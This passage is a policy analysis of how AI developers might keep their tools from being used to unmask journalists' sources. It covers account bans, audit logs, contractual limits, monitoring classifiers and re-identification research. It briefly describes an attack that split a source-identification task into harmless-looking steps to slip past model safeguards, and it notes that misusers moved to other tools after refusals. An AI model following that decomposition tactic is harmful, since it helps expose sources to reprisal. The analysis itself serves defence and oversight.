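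In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning an account linked to Chinese law enforcement that had tried to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The campaign was propaganda, not a search for sources, but the same investigation found efforts to mass-report dissidents' accounts.

These reports show that some officials and contractors try to use commercial chatbots for surveillance work and that a company can catch some of them, but not what share it catches. OpenAI calls its findings a limited snapshot and could not verify that any government used the tools.

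### Measures from research to operation

Before publishing an attack, researchers can ask who could carry it out and what details those people still lack. Lermen and colleagues described their web-searching agent only in general terms and withheld its exact prompts and settings. They also avoided testing it on Hacker News and Reddit users who were trying to stay anonymous.

Lermen and colleagues' own work suggests that withholding details of an attack has limited value. Li had withheld the specifics of the attack that identified scientists in Anthropic's interviews, which split the task into harmless-looking steps to get around the models' safeguards. Lermen and colleagues did not split the task and still, by their own judgement, identified more of the scientists than Li had. They are experts, and a less skilled attacker might have found it harder, but an ordinary commercial model can do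 most of the task, which leaves researchers little to withhold.

**Design.** It may be safer for developers to require a second officer's approval for every search of contact records than to require approval only for searches of reporters' phone numbers. To single out those searches, the software would need a list of reporters' numbers, which would be valuable to anyone hunting for sources. Storing the numbers as scrambled codes would not help much, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a computer that tested a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds.

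Audit logs record who ran which search. The access logs that identified Reality Winner and Terry Albury are fairly good evidence that such records can show what an insider did. A British tribunal also used records to establish, years later, that police had unlawfully obtained journalists' phone data. In both cases someone with power over the insiders read the records. If only the investigators' own managers can read a log, misuse may never be discovered. On the version of Claude built for national security work, a safeguard records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

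Checking customers before a sale should catch the obvious cases, such as a buyer who asks in a tender for warnings about journalists. It will do less to prevent misuse by a buyer who lies, or by a decent buyer whose government later changes. There is little public evidence on how often such checks have stopped a harmful sale.

A developer may be unable to enforce its contract terms. Lin found that Anthropic's limits were "purely contractual", because the company could not see how the department used Claude and could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered. OpenAI tried to fix this by keeping its models on cloud servers, running its own classifiers to detect forbidden uses, and assigning staff with security clearances. It could also end the contract if the department broke the terms. The monitoring gives OpenAI a better chance of noticing misuse, but no outsider has tested whether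 it would.

The appeals court's ruling makes this kind of control riskier for companies that work with the US military. The court counted Anthropic's influence over each new version of Claude as part of the danger, although the company had no control over versions already in use. A supplier that can withdraw its product can protect people the product might harm, but a government may treat that ability as a threat.

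In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Reporters, rather than the company's own checks, had found the misuse. The newspaper also reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the first article. Withdrawing a service can delay a customer and cost it money, but may do little more if the customer can switch to another provider.

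**Operation.** Account bans have the same limit. The code for the monitoring tool in OpenAI's "Peer Review" case mostly referred to a small version of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download, so OpenAI could not shut the tool down by ending its help with the code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that attackers may use several companies' models for different parts of one operation. After ChatGPT refused some requests in the Chinese law-enforcement case, related work continued with other tools, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*.

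Monitoring also puts sources at risk. To catch people who misuse a chatbot, a company has to examine users' conversations, including those of journalists. A reporter who pastes interview notes into a chatbot gives the company a record that prosecutors might later demand. A developer that monitors its users should therefore keep as few records as possible and delete them quickly.

Publishing what the monitoring finds probably helps sources more than any single ban does. Other companies can use OpenAI's reports to learn what to look for, and the reports are among the few public descriptions of what such customers want. Such reports would be more useful if companies also published how many accounts they reviewed and how many bans they reversed.

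### Four kinds of developer

The four parts of foreseeability lead to different duties for different developers. The ratings here are judgements, and the details of a particular product could change them.

| Developer | Likelihood of use against sources | What the tool adds | Control after release | When most of the duty falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a classifier for an intelligence agency | Moderate, often by accident | A lot | Usually little | Before delivery |
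| Seller of staff monitoring | High | Some | Often substantial | Design and sale |
| Maker of a general language model | Low per user, certain overall | A lot when text is the main clue | High on its own servers, none for downloadable models | Operation |
| Academic publishing a re-identification method | Depends on who has the data | Varies widely | Almost none | Before publication |

Intelligence agencies want more of this software. The NSA is turning to AI to help analysts sift through huge amounts of data, and its cybersecurity chief said the tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*). A developer working for such an agency may never see its classifier in use, so it should test beforehand how often the classifier flags reporters, which an error rate for the general population can't show. If the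 classifier flags none of 300 reporters whose work resembles that of the people most at risk, the true rate among similar reporters is probably below 1 percent.

Finding 300 such reporters would itself be sensitive, so the developer might have to use volunteers or simulated records. The developer should also refuse to deliver a system if the agency won't allow an independent review of the people the system flags. Mistakes can lead to imprisonment or death, and the developer won't be there to correct them.

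Companies that sell staff-monitoring software should expect some customers to use it to look for whistleblowers, because nearly every large employer has had a leak and some of its managers will want to know who was responsible. The seller can exclude contacts with inspectors general and regulators from the monitoring data by default, leave out any feature that looks for contact with the press, and forbid retaliation in the contract. These exclusions would not help a thief much, because the software would still record the copying of files. If the seller hosts the system, it can also check whether a customer has switched the protections off.

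These steps would lose the seller some customers, and they would not protect an employee whose manager simply reads the access log. The seller is responsible, but only for what its product adds, such as flagging an employee who has collected documents but not yet told anyone.

For the maker of a general language model, the main difficulty is finding the few harmful requests. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them are attempts to identify a source. A detector that catches 90 percent of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other conversations would find 900 attempts and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Less than 1 percent of the flagged conversations would be real attempts. A company that banned everyone flagged would mostly punish innocent people, including some journalists checking how exposed their own sources are.

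The company can better spot attempts to identify sources by looking at accounts rather than single conversations. A person who asks once who wrote an anonymous post may just be curious, but misuse is easier to recognise when an account uploads staff lists and runs hundreds of comparisons. The company can monitor accounts this way only when the model runs on its own servers. If it releases a model for anyone to download, it has to do all its testing before release, including measuring how well the model can match anonymous text to names.

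An academic faces a different trade-off, because publication also helps the people at risk. Creţu and colleagues' study of phone records gave sources a reason not to rely on a new phone number, and only someone with a large set of call records could carry out the attack it described. Phone companies and states already had the records and the engineers to analyse them, so publishing the method probably added little to their abilities. It also told the public something they had no other way to find out.

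Researchers have more reason for caution when anyone with a few dollars could repeat the attack on public text. They can withhold the working program and still publish the error rates and explain which details give people away. They should avoid naming anyone they identify, and they can warn the organisation that released the data before they publish the paper. If an ordinary chatbot could carry out the same attack from a short request, withholding the program will protect people only briefly, and warning them about the danger becomes more useful.
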